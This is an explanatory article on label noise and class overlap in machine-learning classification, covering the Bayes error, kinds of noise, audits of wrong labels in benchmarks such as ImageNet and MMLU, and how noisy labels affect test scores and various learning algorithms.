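# Label noise and class overlap: how they cause classifier error, and when the remedies work

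## What are label noise and class overlap, and how do they differ?

Label noise and class overlap are two causes of error in classification, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to sort cases into categories. Label noise means that some cases in the data have the wrong category label. Class overlap means that cases from different categories look the same in the information available to the program. Suppose a bank wants to predict which loans will default. If a clerk types "defaulted" for a customer who repaid in full, that record has label noise. If two applicants have the same income, debts and savings, but one repays and the other defaults, the classes overlap. Both applicants' labels are correct, but no rule that uses only those three figures can classify them both correctly.

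Correcting labels fixes label noise but does not reduce class overlap. Because both problems produce examples whose labels disagree with those of similar examples, it is easy to mistake one for the other and spend effort on the wrong one.

### Classifiers and the lowest possible error rate

A classifier is a rule that assigns a class to a case based on its features, which are measured quantities such as an applicant's income or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the standard way to obtain such a rule. A learning algorithm receives a training set, a list of examples that each pair some features with a label. It chooses from a family of possible rules, picking one with a low average loss on those examples. The loss is a numerical penalty for bad predictions. A rule can fit its training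 set and still fail on other cases, so practitioners measure its error rate on a test set of examples not used in training.

A classifier usually makes some errors however large its training set is, because the features seldom fully determine the class. The posterior is the probability of each class given an example's features. If 70% of loan applicants with a certain income, debt and savings repay, the posterior probability of repayment for them is 0.7. The best single prediction for this group is "repaid", which is wrong for 30% of them.

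With two classes, the best classifier picks the class whose posterior is above one half. Its decision boundary, where its prediction switches from one class to the other, lies where the posterior equals one half. At any point in feature space, its chance of error is the smaller of the two posteriors. The average of that smaller posterior over all cases is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach with the given features. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, start from this formula to estimate how much classifiers can still improve on a benchmark.

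A small example shows how the quantities fit together. Take two equally common classes, negative and positive, and a single feature x. Among negative examples x follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. Among positive examples it follows a normal distribution with mean +1 and the same standard deviation. All labels are correct. At a given x the height of the positive curve is proportional to exp(−(x−1)²/2) and the height of the negative curve to exp(−(x+1)²/2). Dividing the first expression by the second leaves exp(2x), the odds that an example at x is positive. Turning odds into a probability gives the posterior of the positive class:

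P(positive | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x))

This equals 0.5 at x = 0, so the best boundary is 0. It rises to 0.73 at x = 0.5 and 0.98 at x = 2. A positive example falls on the wrong side of the boundary when its x is more than one standard deviation below its class mean, which happens with probability 15.9%. By symmetry, the same probability applies to negative examples, so the Bayes error is 15.9%. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 instead of 0 would err on 18.8% of cases. The unavoidable errors are concentrated near x = 0. About 24% of all examples lie within half a unit of that point, but they account for 58% of these errors.

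### Class overlap

Class overlap means that a region of feature space truly contains examples of more than one class. By this definition the two normal curves overlap everywhere, since neither ever falls to zero, so it is more useful to ask how much they overlap and where. In *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance*, Denil and Trappenberg (2011) define overlap more narrowly, as regions where the posteriors of the classes are nearly equal. They point out that even perfect knowledge of how the data arise gives no better than chance accuracy there.

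Overlap produces correctly labeled examples that look mislabeled. In a sample of 1,000 from the two normal curves, about 159 will lie on the wrong side of the best boundary, each with a correct label. Or suppose that a borderline loan applicant defaults, and that applicants with her features default 30% of the time. The best classifier predicts that she will repay, but her label, "defaulted", is correct, and changing it would introduce an error.

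More training examples of the same sort cannot bring the error rate below 15.9% either. They allow a learning algorithm to place the boundary closer to 0, which only brings the error rate down towards that figure. Another feature can help. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap along one feature but separate completely when a second is added. In the example of the normal curves, suppose that a second measurement has the same two distributions as x and that, within each class, the two measurements vary independently. The best classifier then adds the two measurements, and the Bayes error falls from 15.9% to 7.9%. Conversely, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows well-separated classes that begin to overlap when one of two features is removed.

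Overlap depends on both the classes and the features, so the Bayes error is a limit only for a particular choice of features. A new feature can lower that limit only if it carries information about the class, and it reduces error on average, not in every case. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a property whose sale looks almost impossible from the recorded features. Adding that it is a Park Avenue penthouse can bring the chance of a sale close to one half, which makes the outcome harder to predict. A model with more features also generally needs more data to fit.

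### Label noise and its three kinds

Label noise is present when some examples in a dataset have an observed label that differs from their true label. The true label is the class that the label was meant to record, and the observed label is the class recorded in the dataset. The noise rate is the fraction of examples for which the two differ. In *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, a widely used survey, Frénay and Verleysen (2014) trace wrong labels to four sources: too little information for the person labelling, mistakes by experts or cheaper non-expert workers, tasks so subjective that experts disagree, and faults in encoding or transmission. They exclude sabotage and treat label noise as a random process.

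What matters for the remedies is how this random process picks its victims. The usual bookkeeping device is the transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that an example of true class i receives observed label j. Suppose that one bank branch often fails to forward its default notices, while its staff rarely enter a repaid loan as a default:

| True label | Observed "repaid" | Observed "defaulted" |
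|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Defaulted | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Each row sums to 1, and the off-diagonal entries are the error rates of the two classes. If one loan in ten defaults, the overall noise rate is only 3.8%, even though a fifth of defaults are mislabeled. Frénay and Verleysen warn that a low overall rate can coexist with very unreliable labels for a rare class.

Symmetric noise is the simplest kind. Every label has the same chance of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. Frénay and Verleysen compare it to tossing a biased coin to decide whether the label is wrong, then rolling a fair die to choose the replacement. A clerk who mistypes one label in fifty, regardless of what the record contains, produces symmetric noise. With two classes, the two error rates in the matrix are equal, and if they are one half, the labels carry no information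 about the true class.

In class-conditional noise, the error rate depends only on the example's true class, as in the table above. In a medical study that compares patients with healthy controls, for example, a biopsy may be too invasive to perform on the controls, so doctors use a weaker test for them and mislabel them more often. One of the two error rates may exceed one half. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the usual condition that the two rates add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, both rows of the matrix are identical, and an observed label of "defaulted" is equally likely whether or not the borrower defaulted.

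Under instance-dependent noise, the rate varies with each example's features, so each example has its own matrix. For instance, a clerk might tend to enter "defaulted" for any account with a run of late payments, including accounts that the customer eventually cleared. The wrong labels would then be concentrated among borrowers who resemble defaulters. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) create this kind of noise deliberately by degrading images step by step and having a pool of classifiers label the results. Speckle gradually closes the open top of a handwritten 4 until it looks more like a 9, and fading contrast makes a dog resemble a black cat. Theorists often assume a limit on such noise. Under Massart noise, for example, the rate may vary from point to point but must stay below a fixed bound that is less than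 one half.

Frénay and Verleysen adapted their names for the three kinds from the statistics of missing data. These names are common in the literature, but Diochnos reserves the last category for noise that an adversary chooses.

| Kind of noise | What the chance of a wrong label depends on | Name in Frénay and Verleysen | Name in Diochnos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Nothing about the example | Noisy completely at random | Noisy completely at random |
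| Class-conditional | The true class | Noisy at random | Noisy at random |
| Instance-dependent | The features, and often the true class too | Noisy not at random | Noisy at random, unless an adversary picks the labels |

The simpler terms are also ambiguous. Sáez (2022), in *Noise Models in Classification*, reviewed 72 procedures for adding artificial noise to data and found that researchers use "symmetric" for two different procedures. Some replace a label only with a different class, while others draw the replacement from all classes, including the original. With ten classes, the second procedure makes only 45% of labels wrong at a nominal noise level of 50%. "Asymmetric" and "class-conditional" also have several meanings. Published results at the same nominal noise level are therefore not always comparable.

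Sometimes the true class is missing from the list of permitted labels, as with a photograph of a wolf in a collection that allows only "cat" and "dog". *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) lists this as open-set noise, alongside the kinds above. Because no label on the list is correct, somebody has to remove the example or extend the list.

### A practical test

Label noise and class overlap differ in what reduces them. Carefully relabeling the data removes label noise, but the classes still overlap as much as before. Adding an informative feature reduces that overlap, though it doesn't correct any wrong labels.

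Someone can correct the clerk's typing error by comparing the entry with the account statement, which shows that the customer repaid. Adding the customer's employment history to the dataset would not correct the label. Rechecking the borderline applicant's account would only confirm that she defaulted. But if the bank learns that she was about to lose her job when she applied, it may be able to tell her apart from the applicants who looked like her and repaid.

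The test requires care because a second reading of the same illegible form may repeat the first mistake. The new label has to come from better evidence or a more reliable judge. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) suggests that paid crowd workers' random slips are probably easy to fix, while errors on items that people find hard to classify seem harder to fix. The test gives no clear answer when experts disagree because the category itself is vague. A careful second label may then differ from the first without either being a mistake.

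A label can be correct even though nobody could recover it from the features in the dataset, because the labeller may have seen more detail than the dataset keeps. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and Ushio and colleagues treat its labels as though people had assigned them before the pictures were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For a later version, CIFAR-10H, people labelled the shrunken pictures, which made the task harder and their answers less certain. In the example of the speckled 4, labelling the clean image "9" would put a wrong label in the dataset. If the image is so speckled that it could equally be a 9, the label "4" is still right, but the classes overlap.

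Both interventions need information from outside the dataset, either the account statement or a new measurement, because noise and overlap can produce the same distribution of features and observed labels.

### Problems that resemble them

Some authors use "noise" for anything that obscures the relation between features and class, which includes overlap and several other things. Four of these other things are easy to confuse with label noise or overlap.

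Errors in the features, such as a misread income or a faulty sensor reading, corrupt an example's description but leave its label correct. Frénay and Verleysen report evidence that wrong labels are potentially more harmful than feature errors, because an example has many features of varying importance but only one label.

An outlier is an example that is unusual for its surroundings or its class. A wrong label can make an example look like an outlier, but a mislabelled example close to the decision boundary looks ordinary. An example may also be an outlier because it is rare, even if its label is correct.

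Class imbalance means that some classes have many more examples than others. For example, loan defaults are much rarer than repayments. Two classes of very unequal size may still have no overlap and no wrong labels.

Hard-but-correct examples are correctly labelled ones that classifiers often get wrong because they are rare or lie near a class boundary. They are the most troublesome of the four, because good classifiers also repeatedly fail on mislabelled examples. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the mixture of hard and mislabelled examples in the validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose labels people have since rechecked. There were 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main comparison got wrong. The recheck reached a decision on 1,833 of these, of which 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects,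 so a classifier could name something in the picture and still be counted wrong. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

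## How common are wrong labels, and what do they do to test scores?

Even the datasets that researchers use to compare classifiers contain many wrong labels. Guo counted 11.1% of ImageNet validation labels as wrong. In other datasets, the rate ranges from 0.15% for a standard set of handwritten digits to about half for some labels generated by simple automatic rules. Wrong labels in a training set can change what a classifier learns. Wrong labels in a test set distort its score, because a correct prediction on a mislabeled example counts as an error and an incorrect one sometimes counts as correct.

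### Where wrong labels come from

Random slips, such as the clerk's typing error, don't depend on the example being labelled, but most other mistakes do. Labellers with too little information make errors mainly on blurred photographs or half-filled forms, and those using a subjective category disagree mainly over borderline cases. Crowd work, in which many people do small labelling tasks online for a few cents each, produces both random mistakes and ones that depend on the example.

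Datasets scraped from the web often take their labels from the search that retrieved each item. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that the search term usually decided an ImageNet photograph's label, even if another object is more prominent. Labelling rules also make systematic errors. One rule in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* marks a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant", so it mislabels a review whose writer said that nothing about the film was pleasant. Across that paper's 19 rule-labelled datasets, the share of wrong labels ranges from 3% to 50%.

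Faulty instructions also cause wrong labels. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) attributes error rates above 20% to defects in the annotation guidelines rather than to careless annotators. Everyone who follows a bad instruction makes the same mistake, so a majority vote over more labels does not remove it.

### How many labels are wrong

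The best-known audit, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller's *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), covers ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. The researchers first ran confident learning, an algorithm that flags a label when a trained model's predictions contradict it. They then showed flagged examples to five workers each on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. For the two largest datasets, they checked a random sample of the flagged labels and scaled up the result.

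| Dataset | Content | Flagged labels checked | Judged wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
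| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

The average is 3.3%. It is a lower bound, because the workers saw only labels that the algorithm had flagged.

Quick crowd labelling without later curation is much less accurate. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, had three crowd workers label each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and checked the answers against the original labels, which they took as true. A single worker was wrong on about 18% of images. A majority vote of the three cut this to 9.03%, and at least one worker was wrong on 40.21% of images. They released these labels as CIFAR-10N so that others can test remedies on real human mistakes with the answers known.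 For CIFAR-100N, one worker per image chose among 100 classes, and the choice differed from the original label on 40.20% of images, or 25.60% when only the 20 broader groups are compared. Some of those images fit more than one class, so not all of these differences are mistakes.

The mistakes in CIFAR-10N cluster on particular images. Three workers labelled each image, with an error rate of 17.7%. At least one was wrong on 40% of images, and a majority vote left 9% wrong. If the workers had erred independently, those figures would have been 44% and at most 8.3%. Some of the clustering comes from classes that people often confuse, such as trucks and automobiles, but Wei and colleagues' statistical tests show that the mistakes also depend on the individual image.

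An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Published figures for ImageNet range from 6% to 20%. Northcutt and colleagues' 6% includes only flagged labels. When they asked experts to examine a sample of unflagged images, the experts found problems in 16% of them, which brings the total to about 20%. But more than half of these problem images show the labelled object together with an object of another class. Excluding all such images from the total leaves about 11%.

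That is close to Volkov and colleagues' figure of about 12%. Their seven trained annotators relabelled the whole validation set from scratch, marking every object that a viewer would notice at once. The original label counted as right if it matched any of these objects. A third of the images showed more than one class, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes. An older relabelling, using a similar rule, found that 15.7% of the original labels were wrong. Guo found that the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, so the error rate is uncertain by several percentage points even after careful human checks.

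### Faulty questions in language-model benchmarks

When a language model is tested, the reference answer serves as the label. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and estimated that 6.49% of all its questions contain an error. Of the virology questions checked, 57% contained an error and about a third had the wrong option marked as correct.

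Many faults are in the question rather than the answer. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from fifteen older benchmarks by reading every question that at least one of several models got wrong. Among 300 school arithmetic problems from the benchmark GSM8K, one had a wrong answer and 26 were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise defective. Correcting the label doesn't fix a defective question, which has to be rewritten or removed.

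Error rates on some harder tests are far higher. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of them as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. *SALUS* (2026) estimates error rates of 37% for BIRD and 27% for Spider, two benchmarks that ask a model to turn a question into a database query, even after recent clean-ups. These estimates come from an automatic detector, not a hand count.

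### Labels written by language models

Developers also use language models to label data, and the quality of the labels varies with the task and the prompt. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) compares three sets of machine-written labels per dataset for the task of marking names in text. It measures label quality with F1, which combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of true names that the model marked, and equals 100 for perfect labels. Scores ranged from 60.7 to 70.8 on one dataset and from 75.1 to 85.0 on another. On a biomedical dataset, most mistakes were missed names, while elsewhere some prompts led to many names being labeled with the wrong type.

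Other studies of labeling by language models also found many errors. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to sort items such as books into categories, and its error rate ranged from roughly 25% to 58% across datasets. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked 216 samples by hand and rated 56.4% of the annotations by reasoning models as fully correct. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates a model's random errors, which better settings may reduce, from systematic errors caused by ambiguity in the task. The systematic errors depend on the example, much as human mistakes do.

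Newer models can help check labels, but their performance is uneven. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the labels of ImageNet images that classifiers had misclassified. When both called a label wrong, they were right 86% of the time, and together they caught 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, a separate set of photographs that an earlier classifier had misclassified, they caught one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator found. People also miss things that models catch. When GPT-4o disagreed with Volkov and colleagues' trained annotators on a set of hard images, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time.

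### What wrong labels do to a test score

Suppose a test has two classes and symmetric noise at rate r, and a classifier has a true error rate e. A prediction disagrees with the observed label in two cases. Either the classifier is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − r), or the classifier is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)r. If both are wrong they agree, since there are only two classes, and the prediction counts as correct. Therefore:

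measured error = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = e(1 − 2r) + r

With a true error rate of e = 2% and a wrong-label rate of r = 5%, the measured error is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.05 = 6.8%. In a test of 10,000 examples, the classifier makes 200 errors. Ten of them fall on wrong labels and count as correct, which leaves 190. Another 490 correct predictions fall on wrong labels and count as errors. Wrong labels therefore account for 72% of the 680 recorded errors.

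This kind of noise shrinks the measured differences between classifiers. A second classifier with a true error rate of 1% would have a measured error rate of 5.9%. It makes half as many errors as the first, but its measured error is only 13% lower. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2r, so as long as r is below one half, the better classifier still scores higher in a large enough test. In a smaller test, chance can hide the difference. On BIRD, according to *SALUS*, nobody can reliably rank two systems whose scores are within 5.09 percentage points of each other.

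### When wrong labels change a ranking

The formula assumes that wrong labels are independent of the classifier's mistakes. This fails if the classifier has learned the same mistakes that the test labels contain. For example, two classifiers might each err on 2% of the correctly labelled examples in a test where 5% of labels are wrong. On the mislabelled examples, the first also errs 2% of the time, while the second repeats the wrong label 60% of the time. The first has a true error rate of 2.0% and a measured one of 6.8%. The second has a true error rate of 4.9% and a measured one of 3.9%, so the worse classifier scores almost three points better.

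Northcutt and colleagues looked for this effect in 34 ImageNet models and 13 CIFAR-10 models. On the full test sets, correcting the labels left the rankings largely unchanged. On the mislabelled images, it nearly reversed them. On those images, NASNet-large, a high-capacity network, ranked first of 34 with the original ImageNet labels and 29th with the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first.

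Those images made up only 2.9% of the ImageNet test, too few to change the networks' overall ranking. The researchers then raised the share by discarding correctly labelled images at random. At about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, raising the share by 5 percentage points was enough for VGG-11 to overtake the larger VGG-19. But the choice of images may exaggerate the effect on ImageNet. An image entered the subset only if a ResNet-50 favoured a different label and the workers confirmed that label. This selection rule helps networks whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's.

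Correcting labels can reverse the ranking of networks trained in different ways, even on the full ImageNet validation set. In Volkov and colleagues' results, EfficientNetV2, which learned from ImageNet's labels, beat SigLIP2-g, which learned from images paired with text, by 87.07% to 86.74% on the original labels. On the new labels, SigLIP2-g led by 88.99% to 88.23%. Multimodal language models gained 5 to 6 points from the correction, while networks trained on a fixed set of labels gained at most 1.2. The smaller gains are consistent with those networks having learned ImageNet's labelling habits, although the new scoring also accepts any class present in the picture, which helps every model.

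Wrong labels can also give undeserved credit. Guo rescored part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from images that an earlier model failed, and accepted only classes that people had found in each picture. The best model was right on 26% of its recorded errors and wrong on 13% of its recorded successes. Its accuracy rose by only one point, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

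On tests that models have nearly mastered, a few faulty questions can determine how the models rank. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second on GSM8K after the benchmark was revised. Not every such change is meaningful. In Gema and colleagues' virology results, Llama 3.1 405B went from eighth of ten leading models to a tie for first once the faulty questions were removed, but only about 43 questions remained, and it led the next group of models by one question.

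### What an audit can miss

Most audits examine only labels that an algorithm flagged or questions that a model failed. In Northcutt and colleagues' expert review, unflagged images were less likely to have a problem than flagged ones, but they were so much more numerous that they accounted for about 14 of the 20 percentage points. Common and consistent mistakes are especially hard to flag. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large collection of scanned documents, explains that a model trained on such labels learns the mistake and then predicts the wrong label with high confidence. Vendrow and colleagues similarly warn that an audit can miss an ambiguous question if every model happens to interpret it as the answer's writer did.

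Checking only failures can also inflate the corrected score. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six benchmarks. On four of them, the physicists saw only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The review gives strong evidence that the tests were faulty, since on three benchmarks 148 of 152 reviewed failures came from a bad question, a wrong reference answer or an automatic grader that rejected a correct formula in a different form. But on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the set shrank from 202 questions to 116, while faulty questions that the model had answered "correctly" stayed in, and the score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If the model had scored zero on the 86 removed questions, removing them would alone have raised its score to about 82%.

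A random sample avoids this bias. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, checked only confident answers that had scored zero, and acknowledges that its overall error rate therefore remains unknown. Sampling can require few checks if the aim is only to estimate a rate. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested a sampling method on 301,353 words of news text, of which 1.20% had a wrong label, and the method typically reached its target precision after about 280 checks. Finding the individual errors takes far more work. Seven annotators spent about two years reviewing the RVL-CDIP labels.

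## How do wrong training labels damage a classifier?

Wrong training labels that are more common in one class or one region of feature space can shift the boundary that best fits the labels, and more data with the same errors will not correct the shift. If the wrong labels are spread evenly, the best boundary stays the same, but a learning algorithm needs more examples to find it.

### The posterior of the observed label

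A learning algorithm sees only observed labels, so what it estimates is the posterior of the observed label. With two classes, a short formula connects this to the true posterior. Let p be the true posterior of the positive class at some point in feature space. Let a be the share of positives there that carry a negative label, and b the share of negatives that carry a positive label. An example with a positive observed label is either a positive that kept its label, with probability p(1 − a), or a negative that received the wrong one, with probability (1 − p)b. The posterior q of a positive observed label is the sum:

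q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = (1 − a − b)p + b

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) points out that, unless a + b = 1, the formula can be solved for p, giving p = (q − b)/(1 − a − b). Anyone who knew both flip rates could therefore recover the true posterior p from q.

The best classifier for the observed labels switches class where q equals one half. The damage depends on whether p also equals one half there. Two versions of the running example, with its equally common classes centred on −1 and +1, have the same overall noise rate of 20%, but p equals one half at the switch in only one of them.

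In the first version the noise is symmetric, with a = b = 0.2. The formula becomes q = 0.6p + 0.2, so q is one half exactly when p is. The best boundary therefore stays at 0, and the error rate on true labels stays at 15.9%. But the probabilities change. At x = 2 the true posterior is 0.98, while the posterior for the observed labels is 0.79. This wouldn't hurt a bank that only accepts or rejects applicants, but one that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities would overcharge its safest customers.

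In the other version, 40% of positives carry a negative label and all negatives are labelled correctly. Then q = 0.6p, which reaches one half only when p = 5/6, or odds of 5 to 1. Since the odds at x are exp(2x), the boundary moves to (ln 5)/2, or about 0.80. The classifier misses 42.3% of positives, up from 15.9%, and labels 3.6% of negatives as positive, down from 15.9%. Its error rate on true labels rises to 22.9%. On a test set with the same noise, the displaced boundary would appear more accurate than the correct one, because it disagrees with 26.0% of the observed labels and the correct one with 29.5%.

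This damage depends on class overlap. The noise changes the best prediction only where p lies between 1/2 and 5/6, and well-separated classes have few examples there. If the two class centres were at −3 and +3, the same noise would raise the error rate only from 0.13% to 0.18%. If the classes didn't overlap at all, the noise wouldn't change the best predictions.

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, give the general condition, which also covers flip rates that vary from point to point. Where the two rates add up to less than 1 and the best prediction is positive, it survives the noise if

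a − b < (2p − 1)(1 − a − b)

The same condition applies to negatives, with the classes exchanged. Close to the boundary, 2p − 1 is almost zero, so even a small difference between the two rates can change the prediction. If the two rates equal each other at every point and are below one half, no prediction changes, even if some regions are much noisier than others.

Wrong labels can lead a classifier to learn the wrong rule even when fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Angluin and Laird (1988) describe such a case in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, with two kinds of example that are both truly positive. One kind makes up 10% of the data and has a wrong label 60% of the time. The other makes up 90% and has a wrong label 48% of the time. The correct rule, which classifies everything as positive, disagrees with 49.2% of the observed labels, while a rule that classifies the rarer kind as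 negative disagrees with 47.2%. An algorithm that minimizes disagreements therefore becomes more likely to choose the wrong rule as it gets more data.

### The cost of harmless noise

Even symmetric noise makes it harder to identify the best rule. Angluin and Laird analyzed this effect for an algorithm that picks, from a family of rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest observed labels. They assumed that one rule in the family is perfectly correct, so there is no class overlap. Symmetric noise at rate r preserves the expected ordering of the rules, as Diochnos explains, but it shrinks the gaps between them by a factor of 1 − 2r, just as it shrinks the gaps between test scores.

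Chance fluctuations in a disagreement rate shrink only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many examples. Noise at rate r multiplies the number of examples needed by about 1/(1 − 2r)². At a noise rate of 30%, 1,000 labels are about as useful as 160 clean ones.

The running example follows the same pattern when an algorithm must choose between a boundary at 0, with a true error rate of 15.9%, and one at 0.5, with 18.8%. The last column below gives the approximate number of examples the algorithm needs for a 95% probability that the boundary at 0 disagrees with fewer training labels than the one at 0.5.

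| Noise rate | 1/(1 − 2r)² | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 390 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 600 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 2,400 |
| 45% | 100 | 39,000 |

A better algorithm cannot avoid the need for these extra examples if independently flipped labels are all it has. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower limit on the number of examples needed. The limit contains the same factor and holds even for learners that run on quantum computers. Labelling each example several times does not obviously help either. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares labelling many examples once with labelling fewer examples several times and taking a majority vote, and finds that the two need about the same total number of labels. That comparison also assumes independent mistakes, but the crowd workers' mistakes in CIFAR-10N clustered on particular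 images.

Ignoring the noise is close to the best general strategy when nothing is known about where it falls. *Label Noise* (2024) splits the excess error into a part that more data reduces and a part due to regions where the observed labels carry too weak a signal about the true class. The paper proves that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest observed labels comes close to the best possible worst-case guarantee. Serious damage is still possible under this guarantee. In the example with 40% of positives mislabelled, someone who knew the flip rates could restore the boundary to 0 by predicting "positive" whenever q exceeds 0.3, but that threshold can't be determined from the observed labels alone.

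### How different learners respond

These results describe an algorithm that finds the rule with the fewest disagreements. Angluin and Laird proved that this search is NP-complete even for very simple logical rules, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Practical algorithms use other procedures, which differ in how wrong labels affect them.

**Nearest neighbours.** The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new example the label of the most similar training example, so it copies any mistake in that label. In the running example with a very large training set, its error rate is 22.5% when all training labels are correct. This is above the Bayes error of 15.9% because the classifier also copies correct but untypical labels, which occur where the classes overlap. With 20% symmetric noise, its error rate rises to 33.5%.

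A majority vote among k neighbours reduces the effect of wrong labels. Suppose that all the examples near a new one are truly positive and 20% of labels are wrong. A single neighbour gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, a majority of five 5.8% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 0.04% of the time. But a larger k brings in more distant neighbours, whose classes may differ. Cannings and colleagues show that, in large samples, symmetric noise that flips a fraction r of labels multiplies the error from random variation among the neighbours by 1/(1 − 2r)² and leaves the error from distant neighbours unchanged, so the best k is larger than for clean labels. With five features and 30% noise, their formulas imply a k about 2.8 times as large. The excess over the Bayes error is then about 2.3 times as large as with clean labels, but it still shrinks towards zero as the data grow. Earlier work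 had found nearest neighbours fragile mainly because it looked at small samples and small k.

Wrong labels can even help this classifier. Suppose that doctors mislabel malignant tumours mostly when they look benign, and benign ones mostly when they look malignant. Near the boundary, many of the wrong labels then match what the best classifier would predict. This undoes some of the effect of class overlap and makes the boundary easier to find. In one such case, with a noise rate of 10% at the boundary, Cannings and colleagues calculate that the excess error is 8% lower than with clean labels, and their simulations agree well with the theory.

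**Decision trees.** A decision tree splits the data with a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds a certain amount, and predicts the majority class in each final group, or leaf. A common way to choose a test is to minimise Gini impurity, which is 2p(1 − p) for a group in which a fraction p is positive. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2016) shows that symmetric noise, which flips each label with probability r, multiplies the improvement from every test by (1 − 2r)². The best test therefore stays the best if the group is large enough. The majority class in a leaf also stays the same, since noise multiplies the difference between the two class shares by 1 − 2r.

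Wrong labels can mislead a decision tree when the groups being split become small. At 30% noise, a useful test shows only 16% of its true improvement, so a useless one can easily look better by chance. An algorithm that keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single class also builds extra leaves around mislabelled examples and predicts their wrong labels there, much as a single-nearest-neighbour classifier would. Frénay and Verleysen cite several experiments in which wrong labels made trees larger and removing them made trees smaller. Pruning, which cuts back branches after the tree has grown, reduces the harm. The choice of impurity measure matters less. Ghosh and colleagues constructed a case in which 40% noise reverses the choice between two tests under entropy, another common measure, but they rarely saw this happen in simulations.

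A support vector machine looks for a boundary with a wide margin between the classes, and penalises each training example on the wrong side in proportion to its distance from the margin. A mislabelled example deep inside the other class therefore carries a large penalty. If the boundary has to be a straight line, a few such examples can tilt the whole boundary. A more flexible boundary can instead follow the majority label in each region. For flexible boundaries, Cannings and colleagues proved that the standard guarantee on how fast the error approaches the Bayes error is the same with noisy labels as with clean ones, under conditions that include symmetric noise below one half. Others report poor results for support vector machines, which is consistent with this proof because the guarantee covers only the rate of improvement, and the error at any given sample size can still be much larger.

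**Linear discriminant analysis** treats each class as a normal distribution with the same spread. It estimates the class sizes, the class centres and the common spread from the training set, then calculates the boundary from those estimates. Symmetric noise draws the estimated centres together, widens the estimated spread and makes the classes look more equal in size. When the classes are equally common, these distortions cancel out and the boundary is in the right place. Otherwise, the boundary keeps its direction but is almost always displaced, however much data there is.

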